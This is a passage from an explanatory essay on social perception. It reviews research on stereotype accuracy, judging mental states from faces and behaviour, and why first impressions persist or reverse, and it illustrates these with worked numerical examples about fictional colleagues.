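Hodges and Kezer think they overestimated how negative the stereotype would be. Eight research assistants classified 25 of the themes as neutral, 18 as negative and 16 as positive, with two in between. The group of 60 hadn't mentioned terrorism often enough for it to become a theme about what the men would think of themselves, perhaps because students don't like to write such things down. The assistants also thought that only nine themes were distinctive of Middle Eastern men. Others, such as having happy childhood memories of playing with friends, could apply to almost anyone, so some of the "stereotypical" guesses were just sensible guesses about people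 in general.

The choice of questions may also have helped. The interviewer asked about food, religion and family, subjects on which the stereotype is useful. A student who guesses that a man is longing for falafel will often be right if the man has just been asked about his favourite food, but would have had less success if the interviewer had asked about his degree course. The study is good evidence that a mild and partly accurate stereotype can help, but it doesn't test a stereotype that is badly wrong.

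The men's words were a better guide to their thoughts than the stereotype. Coders rated how closely each guess matched what the man said, and the closer guesses were more accurate. This was true even when his words poorly matched his thoughts, though the advantage was smaller. In earlier studies, people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who saw and heard it, while people who saw the film without intelligible speech did much worse. Even a written transcript was more useful than a silent film. Ruth's colleagues don't have her words to guide them, because she said nothing.

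Hodges and Kezer still advise against using stereotypes on purpose. They describe an unpublished experiment with the films of new mothers, in which some participants were told to use their stereotypes and others were told not to. Neither instruction changed average accuracy, but the least accurate participants were those who were told to avoid stereotypes and did make less typical guesses. Hodges and Kezer suspect that a typical guess is often just a sign that the perceiver knows something about the other person's situation, which is better than knowing nothing. If so, someone trying to understand a person from the Middle East would do better to learn about the region, or make friends with people from there, than to rely on stereotypes.

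### How a wrong stereotype can still help

A partly wrong belief about a group can improve a guess about one of its members, because a stranger's behaviour is often such weak evidence that even a rough idea of the group's average helps.

Suppose Hanna wants to know how willing Ruth is to present at a client meeting, on a scale from 0 to 100. Engineers have an average willingness of 40, and individual engineers vary around this with a standard deviation of 10. Hanna has one cue, the tone in which Ruth said "maybe". The figure that Hanna reads from Ruth's tone is right on average, but it scatters around the truth with a standard deviation of 20. (These numbers are invented.)

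If Hanna relies only on the tone, her typical error is 20. If she ignores the tone and assumes that every engineer is at 40, her typical error is 10. She can do slightly better by combining the tone with the group average. The best weight for the tone is the variance among engineers divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the tone's error, or 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the group average. If Ruth's tone suggests 70, Hanna's best guess is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46.

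The blend's error has two sources. Typically, 80% of the gap between Ruth and the average engineer contributes 8 points, and 20% of the error in reading her tone contributes 4. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the typical total error is √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9 points.

Now suppose Hanna's stereotype is wrong and she believes the average engineer is at 25. Her belief is 15 points too low, so her blended guess is too low by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points on average. Her typical error rises from 8.9 to √(12² + 8.9²) = 15.0, which is still smaller than if she had relied on the tone alone.

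Hanna would do better to ignore what she believes about engineers if the stereotype is off by more than √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points. This limit depends on both kinds of scatter. If she had four independent cues instead of one, their average would have an error of 10, the best weight for the cues would be one half, and the limit would fall to √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points.

| Error in the stereotype | Stereotype alone | Blend with one cue | Blend with four cues |
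|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 15 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| 25 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 14.4 |
| Cues alone, for comparison | | 20.0 | 10.0 |

With four cues, a stereotype that is wrong by 15 points raises the error only slightly, from 10.0 to 10.3, because Hanna now gives the cues half of the weight. If she still gave them a weight of 0.2, as she did when there was only one cue, her error would be 14.6.

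Hanna can't know exactly how wrong her stereotype is, or she would correct it. But she may know that her beliefs about professions are usually about 15 points too high or too low. She should then treat the average as less certain and give Ruth's tone a weight of 0.45, which would reduce her typical error from 15.0 to 13.4. A person who doubts a stereotype can still use it but should give it less weight.

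These are average errors across many engineers, and the blend is less accurate for unusual ones. If an engineer's willingness is 60, Hanna's guesses will average 44 even if her belief about engineers is exactly right. Each guess is likely to be too low, and the engineer may lose several chances to present. As with the nod in the kitchen, the stereotype may also affect how the "maybe" sounds to Hanna, in which case she has counted the stereotype twice.

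The students in both film studies were in much the same position as Hanna with her single cue. They had a few minutes of film of a stranger, so it makes sense that guesses in line with a fairly accurate stereotype did better. Neither study measured how wrong the students' beliefs were or how much weight they gave them, so the calculation is a plausible but untested explanation of the results.

### Knowing when to trust an impression

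Hanna could also start from her impression of Ruth's character. An accurate impression should help, but an inaccurate one may not. Long and colleagues used real people to test whether those who judge traits more accurately also judge mental states more accurately, as the Mind-space account predicts.

The researchers filmed eight people in mock job interviews, working in pairs, with each person acting once as interviewer and once as candidate. Everyone had completed a personality questionnaire. Halfway through each interview and at the end, both people privately reported their thoughts, such as how well they were doing and what they believed the other person thought of them. These reports served as the right answers for scoring perceivers' guesses. If a candidate with excellent technical skills believes those skills are poor, a perceiver who guesses that the candidate believes this is correct.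 The eight had little reason to lie, since only the researchers would see their answers.

Fifty-five young adults each watched four filmed interviews. They rated the traits of both people in each interview and guessed their answers after reading a short written profile, halfway through the film and at the end. When participants changed their minds about a person's traits, they also changed their guesses about that person's mental states. Errors in the two judgements were correlated too.

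Rating a trait one point too high on a five-point scale was associated, on average, with guessing a mental state 0.9 points too high on a scale from 0 to 100. This small average combines relationships that run in opposite directions. For example, overestimating how emotional a candidate is might lead a participant to overestimate her nervousness and underestimate her confidence. The figure varied widely across combinations of trait and mental state, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Even that is small compared with the variation the model left unexplained, which had a standard deviation of 22.5 points.

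The result is also weaker evidence about accuracy than it first appears. Long and colleagues calculated each error by subtracting the right answer from the participant's answer, and the right answer was the same for everyone who judged the same candidate at the same moment. So the analysis largely compares participants who gave high trait ratings with those who gave lower ones, and finds that their guesses about mental states differed too. Like Lin and Thornton's experiments, this shows that people's guesses follow their impressions, but it is weaker evidence that a correct impression produces a correct guess. Under the model, a participant who got a trait exactly right would still be wrong about the mental state by an amount that varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

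Participants also always rated traits before mental states, so they may have tried to keep the two consistent. Someone who had just called a candidate very outgoing might have hesitated to say that she felt shy.

In *Metacognition facilitates theory of mind through optimal weighting of trait inferences* (2025), Long, Catmur and colleagues examined whether knowing when an impression is right helps people guess what others are thinking. Participants did the interview task and also rated their confidence in their judgements of people's traits. Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking, which here meant being sure of correct trait judgements and unsure of incorrect ones. The researchers expected participants with better metacognition to guess mental states more accurately, but they found no such simple relationship.

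They did find that how much the accuracy of a trait judgement mattered to the accuracy of the guess about the mental state depended on how sure participants felt about the trait. This suggests that people give more weight to the traits they feel sure about. Suppose Hanna feels certain that Ruth is agreeable and is only half convinced that Ruth is introverted. She will probably guess that Ruth would volunteer to present. That is sensible if her certainty is justified, but if it isn't, it will mislead her more than a vague impression would have. The effect of confidence was larger among participants with poorer metacognition, whose confidence was more likely to be misplaced.

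Participants judged the traits of people like themselves more accurately, but they were also overconfident in those judgments, especially if they had an inaccurate view of their own character. Suppose Piet thinks he is calm but is actually rather anxious. If he meets someone who reminds him of himself, he may feel sure that she is calm too and be wrong about both of them.

Confidence is sometimes a useful guide to accuracy. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* describes a study by Borkenau and colleagues in which people judging strangers were most confident about extraversion, the only trait for which their judgements matched the strangers' own reports to a significant degree.

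Confidence seems to be a less useful sign of accuracy when people think about those they disagree with. Payne and colleagues describe earlier research in which participants were less accurate about the views of such people but remained highly confident. In their own experiments, participants learned a stranger's opinion on one statement and predicted the stranger's opinion on another. The researchers counted the stranger as part of the participant's own group if the two had agreed on the first statement.

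That definition makes the task easier for one's own group. The researchers had chosen pairs of statements on which people's answers tend to go together, so participants who agreed with the stranger on the first statement would often be right just by giving their own opinion on the second. Higher accuracy about one's own group could therefore come from projection rather than better understanding. The researchers had also chosen strangers who gave the most common answers, so participants could do well by knowing what people usually think, as with the typical thoughts of new mothers. Feedback about particular strangers made participants' confidence more realistic, so people can learn when not to trust their impressions if somebody corrects them. Ruth's colleagues are unlikely to get such corrections unless they ask her.

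### Trusting a face with money

A face is often people's first cue about a stranger's intentions. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) tested how useful this cue is in a game with real money. One player starts with 12 Swiss francs and can send 10 of them to a second player. The researchers triple the amount, and the second player decides how much of the 30 francs to return. Sending the money pays off only if the second player returns more than 10.

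The researchers photographed 31 people who had already decided how much they would return. On average they returned 6.78 francs, and nine of them never returned anything. Other students then saw the photographs and decided whom to trust. One group of 56 saw the original faces, cropped to hide hair and jewellery. Another 75 saw versions the researchers had edited to look more or less trustworthy.

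The students used the faces to decide whom to send money to. Those who saw the original photographs were more likely to send money to people who looked trustworthy to them, and in the other group, editing the photographs changed who received it. But the students were no more likely to send money to people who would return more of it. The table compares the average earnings over 31 rounds of students who saw the original faces with the expected earnings of players who ignore faces.

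| Strategy | Earnings in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 210 |
| Students looking at the faces | 257 |
| Decide at random | 260 |
| Trust no one | 310 |

A player who knew only that the average person in this sample returned less than 10 francs would have earned 53 francs more than the students did. Hanna got the same advantage from the group average. The students can't be faulted for not knowing the average, since they got no feedback, but the comparison shows how little the faces helped them.

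Some students may have sent money out of politeness, without expecting to get any back. So in a second study, 266 people earned more if they correctly predicted how the photographed players would behave. Their predictions were unrelated to what the players had returned, whether or not the photographs were cropped.

Both studies used the same 31 players, enough to rule out a strong link between looks and honesty but not a weak one. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the results of many studies and found a weak correlation of 0.14 across faces between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy. Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 400 faces. A separate analysis of whether perceivers do better than chance gave an effect of 0.27. Perceivers were better at detecting aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness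 than honesty or fairness with money.

If the 0.14 correlation is real, and looks and honesty both follow a bell curve, someone who picks the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers will pick the more trustworthy one about 54 or 55 times out of 100. In a blend like Hanna's, the best weight for a face would be 0.14², or about 0.02, which would reduce her typical error from 10 to 9.9. Foo and colleagues reasonably conclude that this accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

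People give faces far more weight than that. In the trust game, when a student rated a player's face one standard deviation more trustworthy, that player had more than twice the odds of receiving money. Jaeger and colleagues add that people rely on faces even when they have better information, and that these impressions influence hiring and criminal sentencing. Unlike beliefs about new mothers, impressions from faces can mislead people because they contain very little truth.

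The evidence comes mainly from still photographs and Western countries. A real encounter offers more cues, such as what a person says and how she says it, and judgements based on those could be more accurate.

### How accurate are stereotypes?

Hanna's calculation depends on how wrong her belief about engineers is, and psychologists disagree about how wrong stereotypes usually are. Gordon Allport suggested in the 1950s that some stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". According to a Macmillan social psychology textbook, the kernel is a real difference between the averages of two groups, which observers exaggerate and apply to every member, even though the groups overlap far more than they differ.

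The psychologist Lee Jussim and his colleagues have compared people's beliefs about groups with measured facts such as census figures and school results. They argue that many beliefs about ethnic groups and about men and women match the facts quite well, and that psychologists assumed stereotypes were false without checking. Jussim accepts that beliefs about national character are an exception. In 2005, Terracciano and colleagues compared such beliefs with personality measurements from 49 cultures and found that they didn't match.

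Much of the disagreement is about what counts as accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by correlating beliefs with facts, but the correlation can be perfect even when every belief is wrong. Suppose someone believes the average willingness to present is 25 among engineers and 75 among salespeople, when the true figures are 40 and 60. This person ranks the groups correctly but is wrong about each by 15 points. An error of that size was enough to make the stereotype slightly harmful once Hanna had four cues.

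The facts used to check a stereotype can be uncertain too. Census figures are reasonably reliable, but for traits such as shyness researchers usually rely on questionnaires, and engineers may compare themselves with other engineers when they answer. If so, shy engineers could report being quite sociable, and a true belief that engineers tend to be shy would look false.

Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian have also objected that people don't usually hold stereotypes as numbers. Someone may believe that engineers are reserved without ever having considered what proportion are. People accept such general statements on modest evidence. They agree, for example, that ticks carry Lyme disease, although most ticks don't. But when they hear one about an unfamiliar group, they tend to assume that it is true of nearly all the members. A person could therefore give a sensible percentage in a questionnaire and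 still be very surprised to meet a talkative engineer. Jussim's comparisons use the percentages people give, while Ruth's third colleague probably relies on the general statement.

Both sides have focused on traits, abilities and social facts, but guessing someone's thoughts takes more than those. Payne and colleagues cite research on political beliefs that comes closer to what people think. It found that Republicans overestimated how extreme Democrats' views were on taxes, abortion, gay rights and racial policy. They got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size, as Allport's idea would suggest. People could correct this belief quite easily by reading a survey, but they would first need a reason to doubt it.

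The stereotype of new mothers may have worked well because, like the guesses about the bus driver, it mostly concerns a situation. People who look after a newborn lose sleep, whatever their character. If stereotypes about situations are more accurate, a colleague who thinks of Ruth as a newcomer may guess better than one who thinks of her as an engineer. Researchers could test this by filming new employees from several professions, asking some perceivers to think about each person's job and others about the person's first week, and comparing their guesses with the thoughts the employees reported.

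## Why an early impression outlasts later evidence

A wrong first impression of Ruth would do little harm if her colleagues dropped it as they got to know her. In the example with four cues, Hanna's mistaken belief about engineers added almost nothing to her error, but only because she noticed every cue and took each one at face value. Real observers may interpret later cues in the light of earlier ones, miss them, or never spend enough time with Ruth to see them.

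### The same words in a different order

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of words describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The students who heard the good qualities first tended to describe an able person whose faults didn't outweigh his merits. Those who heard "envious" first tended to describe someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. They were also less likely to think he was happy or sociable, although the list mentioned neither quality. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information influences a judgement more than later information does.

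Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. Stubbornness may look like principle in an intelligent, hard-working person and like spite in an envious one. Norman Anderson later offered a simpler explanation, that people pay less attention as the list goes on. When he and Stephen Hubert asked participants in 1963 to recall the words as well as judge the person, which gave them a reason to listen to the end, the primacy effect disappeared.

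That result favours Anderson's explanation for lists of words, but both processes could affect how people see Ruth, and each needs a different remedy. If her colleagues stop paying attention after the first week, a reason to keep watching would help. If they think she is arrogant and take her later jokes as sarcasm, watching more closely will only seem to confirm their impression.

### Two neighbourhoods and one test

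Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, tested whether people interpret the same behaviour differently depending on what they expect. They told 70 Princeton students that the study was a trial of a new form for teachers, and asked them to assess a nine-year-old girl in the fourth grade. Some students watched a film of her playing in a bare, fenced-in schoolyard near run-down houses, and read that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw the same girl in a park with trees near large suburban houses, and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a writer.

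Half of the students in each group then assessed her. The other half first watched a 12-minute film of her answering 25 test questions. The film was the same for both groups, and the researchers had designed it to be inconclusive. She got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong, and seemed attentive at some points and distracted at others.

Students who saw only the girl's background placed her close to her actual grade, whichever background they had seen. In mathematics, the two groups' estimates were about a fifth of a school year apart, but the gap was about a full year among students who had also watched the test. The same inconclusive film had widened the gap, although one might expect evidence about the girl herself to narrow it.

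The students' other answers suggest how this happened. Those who expected her to do well thought the test was harder, rating it at an average grade level of 4.8, compared with 3.9 among the others. They also remembered her answering more questions correctly, 94% of the easy ones compared with 79%, and 69% of the moderate ones compared with 53%. One student who thought she was poor wrote that she had "difficulty accepting new information", while one who thought she was well off credited her with an "ability to apply what she knows to unfamiliar problems". These comments are guesses about what was going on in her mind as she answered, as well as judgements of her ability.

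Darley and Gross conclude that people treat a weak stereotype as a hypothesis. They don't think a parent's job is enough to judge a child by, so they wait for evidence, but then look for evidence that fits the stereotype. Because the evidence comes from the child's own behaviour, they feel they have judged her fairly. But the students didn't always wait. Those who thought the girl was well off rated her as more motivated, sociable and mature even without seeing the test film.

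Another possible explanation for the gap in the ability ratings is that the students formed an opinion from the girl's background at once, but kept it to themselves until the test film made it seem acceptable to express. Darley and Gross acknowledge this, though they had promised the students anonymity to make it less likely. Vincent Yzerbyt and colleagues later found that participants judged a person more stereotypically when they wrongly believed they had received information about him as an individual. So believing they have evidence can lead people to express a stereotype even when there is no evidence for them to misread.

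The experiment had only 15 students in each of its four main groups, and later attempts to replicate it have largely failed. Baron, Albright and Malloy found nearly the opposite pattern in 1995. Social class affected judgements when participants had not seen the child perform, but had little effect when they had. In his *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), Jussim lists failed replications of classic expectation studies among his reasons for thinking that expectation effects are real but usually weak.

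The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* claims that stereotypes often influence judgements when information about the individual is missing or ambiguous. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether ambiguous information slightly weakens a stereotype or strengthens it. Darley and Gross's result is too fragile to show that ambiguous information usually strengthens stereotypes, but it still illustrates well how people can find support for opposite opinions in the same film.

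### An impression that loses its basis

Nobody knew the girl's true ability, so it is hard to say how wrong either group was. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, avoided this problem by giving participants evidence and then retracting it. They asked female high school students and undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of sensitivity to other people. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, but they had chosen the feedback in advance, so it did not reflect her performance.

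The researchers then explained this to each participant. Anyone who understood should have gone back to her earlier opinion of herself. But participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

In the second experiment, observers watched and overheard the whole session, including the explanation. Ross and colleagues found that they also kept much of their first impression of the participant's ability. Because the observers weren't judging themselves, a wish to think well of oneself can't fully explain the result.

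The usual explanation is that people store an impression together with the reasons they find for it. Someone told that a woman scored well on a test of recognising real suicide notes may recall that she listened carefully, or decide that she has a sensitive face. If the score turns out to be meaningless, those reasons remain, and they seem independent of it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross found some support for this in 1980. Their participants read two invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters, and still believed in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious. The results suggested that participants' own explanations of the link helped sustain their belief.

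Later research has largely confirmed that telling people the truth once often isn't enough to undo a false impression. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, review studies in which false feedback kept its influence after researchers had explained the deception. They also cite research on jurors, whose verdicts still reflect inadmissible evidence after a judge has told them to disregard it. Some study participants may reasonably doubt the explanation because it comes from someone who has just admitted to lying, but jurors don't have that reason to doubt the judge.

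In a memory study by Greenspan and Loftus, participants watched a film of a theft, and some then answered questions that mentioned false details, such as a red jacket when the jacket had been grey, or a stolen camera when the thief had taken a wallet. About a week after a standard explanation of the study, some of them still gave the false answers. In a second study with 439 people, the effect disappeared when the explanation named the false details and described how the questions had introduced them. Ross and colleagues had similarly found that participants generally lost their false impressions of themselves if the researchers also explained how impressions outlast the evidence for them.

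People can also stop believing something and still picture it. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which interviewers led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened. After the researchers told them the truth, 38% of those with a false memory no longer believed the ride had happened but still had traces of the memory. Suppose a colleague hears that Ruth walked out of her last job in a rage, then learns it was a different Ruth. He may accept the correction and still picture her slamming a door whenever she looks annoyed.

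### A cue that comes too late

The girl's test and the suicide notes concern ability, but in *Cue competition in mental state inference*, Mata, Vaz and Palma studied whether learning one good behavioural cue to someone's feelings stops people from learning another. Suppose Piet learns at work that Ruth fidgets with her ring when she is anxious. Later they start having lunch together, where she both fidgets with her ring and taps her foot when she is anxious. The tapping is as good a sign as the fidgeting, but Piet may not learn it because he can already tell from the ring that she is anxious. If Ruth then takes the ring off, he will miss her anxiety. Psychologists call this blocking, and they have observed it in humans and other animals.

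In the third and most careful experiment, 30 students learned to infer a man's feelings from his behaviour and saw the correct answer after each guess. The researchers paired ten behaviours with ten feelings at random for each student, so nobody could rely on common sense. The table gives an example.

| Stage | Blocked behaviour | Comparison behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Fidgets with ring: anxious | (not shown) |
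| Second stage | Fidgets with ring and taps foot: anxious | Coughs and crosses arms: bored |
| Test | Taps foot and coughs: what is he feeling? | |

By the time of the test, each student had seen the man tap his foot ten times and cough ten times, and each behavior had always gone with its own feeling. Someone who had learned both pairings equally well would choose "anxious" and "bored" about equally often. The students chose the comparison feeling, "bored" in this example, significantly more often.

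The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known explanation in 1972. On their account, people learn only when an outcome surprises them. Each time, the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome changes by a fraction of the difference between what happened and what all the cues present had led the learner to expect:

change in link = learning rate × (outcome − sum of the links for the cues present)

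Suppose, for illustration, that the outcome counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. After the ring alone has appeared with anxiety ten times, its link is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. When foot-tapping joins it, only about 0.03 of the outcome is still unpredicted. The two cues share that remainder, so the link for foot-tapping never rises above about 0.015. Coughing and arm-crossing start with no links and share the whole outcome, so each ends up at about 0.5. Foot-tapping and coughing have appeared equally often, but the link for coughing is more than thirty times as strong.

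The students' responses don't fit the formula exactly. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the blocked behaviour was weaker than the one that blocked it, but no weaker than the comparison behaviours. Mata and colleagues suggest that the students had already linked the comparison feeling to another behaviour, which made it harder to link it to new ones. The formula doesn't predict this, because that other behaviour was absent when the comparison pair appeared. In the second experiment, the students had seen the blocking behaviours twice as often as the blocked ones, so practice could explain the difference. The evidence for blocking in mentalising therefore comes largely from the smallest of the three experiments.

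Blocking can be sensible when someone is looking for causes. If one medicine already cures a headache, getting the same result after adding a second gives no reason to credit the second. But behaviours are effects of feelings, and one feeling can cause several. Ruth's anxiety can make her both fidget and tap her foot, so learning that fidgeting is a sign of anxiety is no reason to ignore the foot-tapping. Some theories predict that people recognise this and learn both signs, but the students in Mata and colleagues' study apparently didn't.

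These experiments concern one behaviour blocking another, but a stereotype might have the same effect. Mata and colleagues describe a study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues that suggests this. When participants explained why students had passed or failed a course, thinking about factors related to a stereotype made them look less for other factors that predicted the result. If the third colleague already thinks Ruth is quiet because she is an engineer, he has less reason to notice that she only goes quiet when a particular manager is in the room.

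### The people nobody goes back to

Piet at least keeps having lunch with Ruth. A colleague who thinks she is arrogant will probably sit somewhere else, and then he won't see anything that could change his mind.

Suppose every colleague in the building gives a helpful answer 70% of the time, and Piet keeps asking each person for help until their unhelpful answers outnumber the helpful ones. He will give up on 30% of them after the first request, and on about 43% in total, although they are all equally helpful. If he asked everybody ten times before deciding, he would wrongly judge about 5% of them to be unhelpful more often than not. The first rule leads to more mistakes because a run of unhelpful answers ends his contact with a person, so later helpful answers can't correct his impression.

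If Piet wrongly thinks that someone is helpful, he will go back to them and find out, but if he wrongly thinks that they are unhelpful, he will stay away and won't learn of his mistake. The economist Jerker Denrell pointed out this asymmetry in 2005. It means that unfavourable impressions should last longer than favourable ones, even among people who interpret everything they see correctly.

Suraiya Allidina and William Cunningham tested a similar idea about groups in 2021, with participants who chose whether to approach or avoid members of invented groups. People who avoid a group after bad experiences miss the good ones they would have had, so their poor opinion of it persists. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths showed in 2022 that people can form false beliefs about groups even without a bad experience. In their two online experiments, with 2,404 adults, all the groups were equally rewarding to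 deal with. Participants who did well with one group early on tended to stay with it, so they never learned that the others were as good and came away believing in differences that didn't exist.

It was reasonable for each participant to stay with a group that was working out well. Exploring has drawbacks, and when there are plenty of pleasant people to have lunch with, Piet loses almost nothing by skipping Ruth, but Ruth loses much more if everybody else skips her for the same reason.

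People may become more confident in a stereotype without learning anything new. In one set of experiments, participants made stereotyped guesses about people, and only some were told whether they were right. Those who got no feedback stereotyped more as time went on, as if they took each untested guess as evidence for the next. Those whose feedback mostly contradicted the stereotype didn't stereotype any less than they had at the start.

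Meeting the person doesn't always correct a first impression, because the observer chooses what to ask. In other experiments, participants asked to find out whether someone was an extravert mostly planned questions that looked for extraverted behaviour, while those asked about introversion mostly looked for introverted behaviour. The people they questioned then gave answers that fitted. If a colleague asks Ruth whether she finds big meetings tiring, she will probably think of one that was. But Trope and Bassok found in 1982 that people prefer questions that would distinguish the two possibilities when such questions are on offer.

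### Attractive partners who lose money

Young (2021), in *People prefer more attractive financial partners*, describes two experiments by the psychologists Gayathri Pandey and Vivian Zayas in which a false good impression lasted surprisingly long, even though people who go back to those they think well of should soon correct it. In *What is a face worth?*, Pandey and Zayas gave students an imaginary $2,000 and photographs of four "financial partners", two attractive and two unattractive. In each round, a student chose a partner to invest with and learned whether the investment had made or lost money. One attractive and one unattractive partner were good investments over time. The other two offered some large immediate gains but did badly in the long run.

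In the first experiment, 91 students made 50 choices among men and 50 among women. Even after this feedback, they preferred the attractive partner who was a bad investment to the unattractive one who was a good investment, and thought that the attractive partners had been more helpful. In the second, 135 people made 100 choices among the same four partners. They learned to favour the good investments, but at the end they still chose the attractive bad partner as often as the unattractive good one. After a loss, they returned sooner to an attractive partner than to an unattractive one.

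The participants trusted the attractive partners more, and Pandey and Zayas's analysis suggests that this trust explains their choices. A simpler explanation is that people enjoy looking at attractive faces and will accept imaginary losses to do so. The bad partners were also hard to recognise because they sometimes paid well. As Young notes, more rounds might have removed the preference, and the participants were American students who saw only White faces. The experiments do show that plenty of feedback is not always enough to correct an early impression when the feedback is noisy and little depends on it.

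### Filing Ruth as an exception

Suppose the third colleague does get to know Ruth, and finds her funny, talkative and bored by technical problems. He could conclude that engineers are more varied than he had thought, or he could decide that Ruth isn't a typical engineer and keep his beliefs about the rest. Psychologists call the second response subtyping, which means putting someone who breaks a stereotype in a separate category so that the stereotype survives.

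Samuel Gershman and Mina Cikara explain subtyping as a by-product of how people learn which groups exist. On their account, an observer has to work out from people's traits who belongs together. When he meets somebody very different from the other members of a group, he can conclude either that the group is more varied than he thought or that this person belongs to another group. The more alike he thinks the members are, the less probable the first explanation seems, and the more readily he will put the newcomer in another group.

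A few striking exceptions can change a stereotype less than many mild ones. Renee Weber and Jennifer Crocker found evidence of this in 1983, when they gave participants a fixed amount of information that contradicted a stereotype about an occupation. Stereotypes changed more when the researchers spread that information over many members of the occupation than when they concentrated it in a few. An observer can dismiss three wildly talkative engineers out of thirty as exceptions, but he can't do that if all thirty are a little more talkative than he expected.

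Subtyping is sometimes reasonable. Ruth came to engineering after ten years as an actor, so she may be unlike most engineers, and one unusual person is weak evidence about a large group. But if an observer treats every engineer he gets to know as an exception, none of them can change his stereotype.

### One fact that changes everything

Some impressions do reverse within minutes. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson showed this in seven experiments, published in 2015, about an invented man called Francis West. Participants read that he had broken into his neighbours' houses, caused damage and taken "precious things" from the bedrooms. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children.

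The researchers measured automatic reactions as well as considered opinions. In one measure of automatic reactions, the affect misattribution procedure, participants briefly see a face, then an unfamiliar Chinese character, and rate how pleasant the character is. People who like the face tend to like the character more, even when they are trying to judge only the character. Participants' automatic reactions to Francis West went from negative to positive after one new fact, and the change was still there three days later. Psychologists had often assumed that such reactions change slowly, through many repetitions.

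The new fact worked because it changed the meaning of what participants already knew. Good news that didn't explain the break-ins failed to reverse their reactions. Participants also needed at least a moderate amount of attention to spare, which suggests that they had to think the story through again. They revised their guess about the man's intentions, since he did the same things in both versions but in the second he meant to save the children.

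Jeremy Cone and Ferguson found that a fact can also reverse an impression without explaining anything away, if people think it reveals what someone is really like. After learning many good things about a man, participants reacted negatively to him as soon as they read that he had done something appalling. Bad impressions were harder to reverse this way than good ones. Shen, Mann and Ferguson later showed that learning about revealing behaviour can override automatic reactions to a face that looks trustworthy or untrustworthy.

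Rubinstein and Jussim (2019), in *Individuating Information Can Intensify and Reverse Implicit Stereotypes in Person Perception*, report that facts about a person that contradict a stereotype can also reverse its automatic application to that person, and that facts that fit the stereotype can strengthen it. Their first study used two positive racial stereotypes, so a general liking or disliking of either group couldn't produce the result. But McConnell and colleagues found in 2008 that people's considered opinions of a man followed his behaviour, while their automatic reactions followed his appearance when he was visibly overweight or Black.

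Nearly all of these studies use invented people whom participants have known for a few minutes. Participants have no stake in their opinion of Francis West, and they haven't told friends about him or avoided him for a year. The facts are also unusually clear, whereas Ruth may be the kindest person in the building without ever showing it as clearly as by carrying a child out of a fire.

### A surprise in the scanner

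Brain imaging gives some further evidence that people notice when someone defies their expectations. Kim's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Structure, Dynamics, and Developmental Trajectory of Person Models*, describes a study in which participants learned about fictional people. Each fictional person first did two or four good things, or two or four bad things, to create a weaker or stronger impression, and then did two things of the opposite kind. Brain regions used for mentalising were more active when the new behaviour contradicted a strong, positive impression.

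People therefore don't simply ignore behaviour that doesn't fit their impression, but the activity doesn't show how they respond to it. A participant who learns that a generous man has stolen something may decide that he is less generous than he seemed, or may look for an innocent reason, and both involve thinking about his mind. Kim suggests that looking for such a reason is one way a strong impression survives. Sometimes people stop thinking about the surprising behaviour instead, and then the activity should fall. Studies of close friends and members of one's own group have found both increases and decreases in activity.

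Bad behaviour usually changes adults' opinions more than good behaviour does, at least in moral matters. Kim gives the standard explanation that both good and bad people have reasons to behave well, but good people rarely behave badly. For example, a man who returns a lost wallet may be honest or may have noticed a camera, but there are fewer innocent explanations for stealing from a charity box. In another study in the thesis, children aged six to nine also changed their minds more after bad behaviour, although earlier research found that children around this age tend to give more weight to good behaviour.

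### How many excuses one explanation can cover

An impression survives contrary evidence when people can believably explain that evidence without changing the impression. Darley and Gross's students could explain the girl's wrong answers by deciding that the test was hard. People who thought a man was a thief could not believably keep that impression after learning that he had been rescuing children from a fire.

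Suppose Hanna now works with Ruth and thinks there is only a 5% chance that Ruth is unreliable, while Piet thinks the chance is 50%. In this invented example, unreliable people miss half of their deadlines, and reliable people miss one in twenty because of something outside their control. Ruth misses two deadlines in a row.

| Probability that Ruth is unreliable | Hanna | Piet |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 50% |
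| After one missed deadline | 34% | 91% |
| After two, if each had to have its own excuse | 84% | 99% |
| After two, if one excuse could cover both | 21% | 83% |

After one missed deadline, Hanna still thinks Ruth was probably unlucky, and she is right to, given what she believed before. If a second piece of bad luck would have to be unrelated to the first, two in a row are very unlikely, and Hanna changes her mind. But if one cause, such as an overloaded team, would have delayed both pieces of work, the second missed deadline makes Hanna less suspicious than she was after the first. This is because an overloaded team would certainly miss both deadlines, while an unreliable person would miss both only a quarter of the time.

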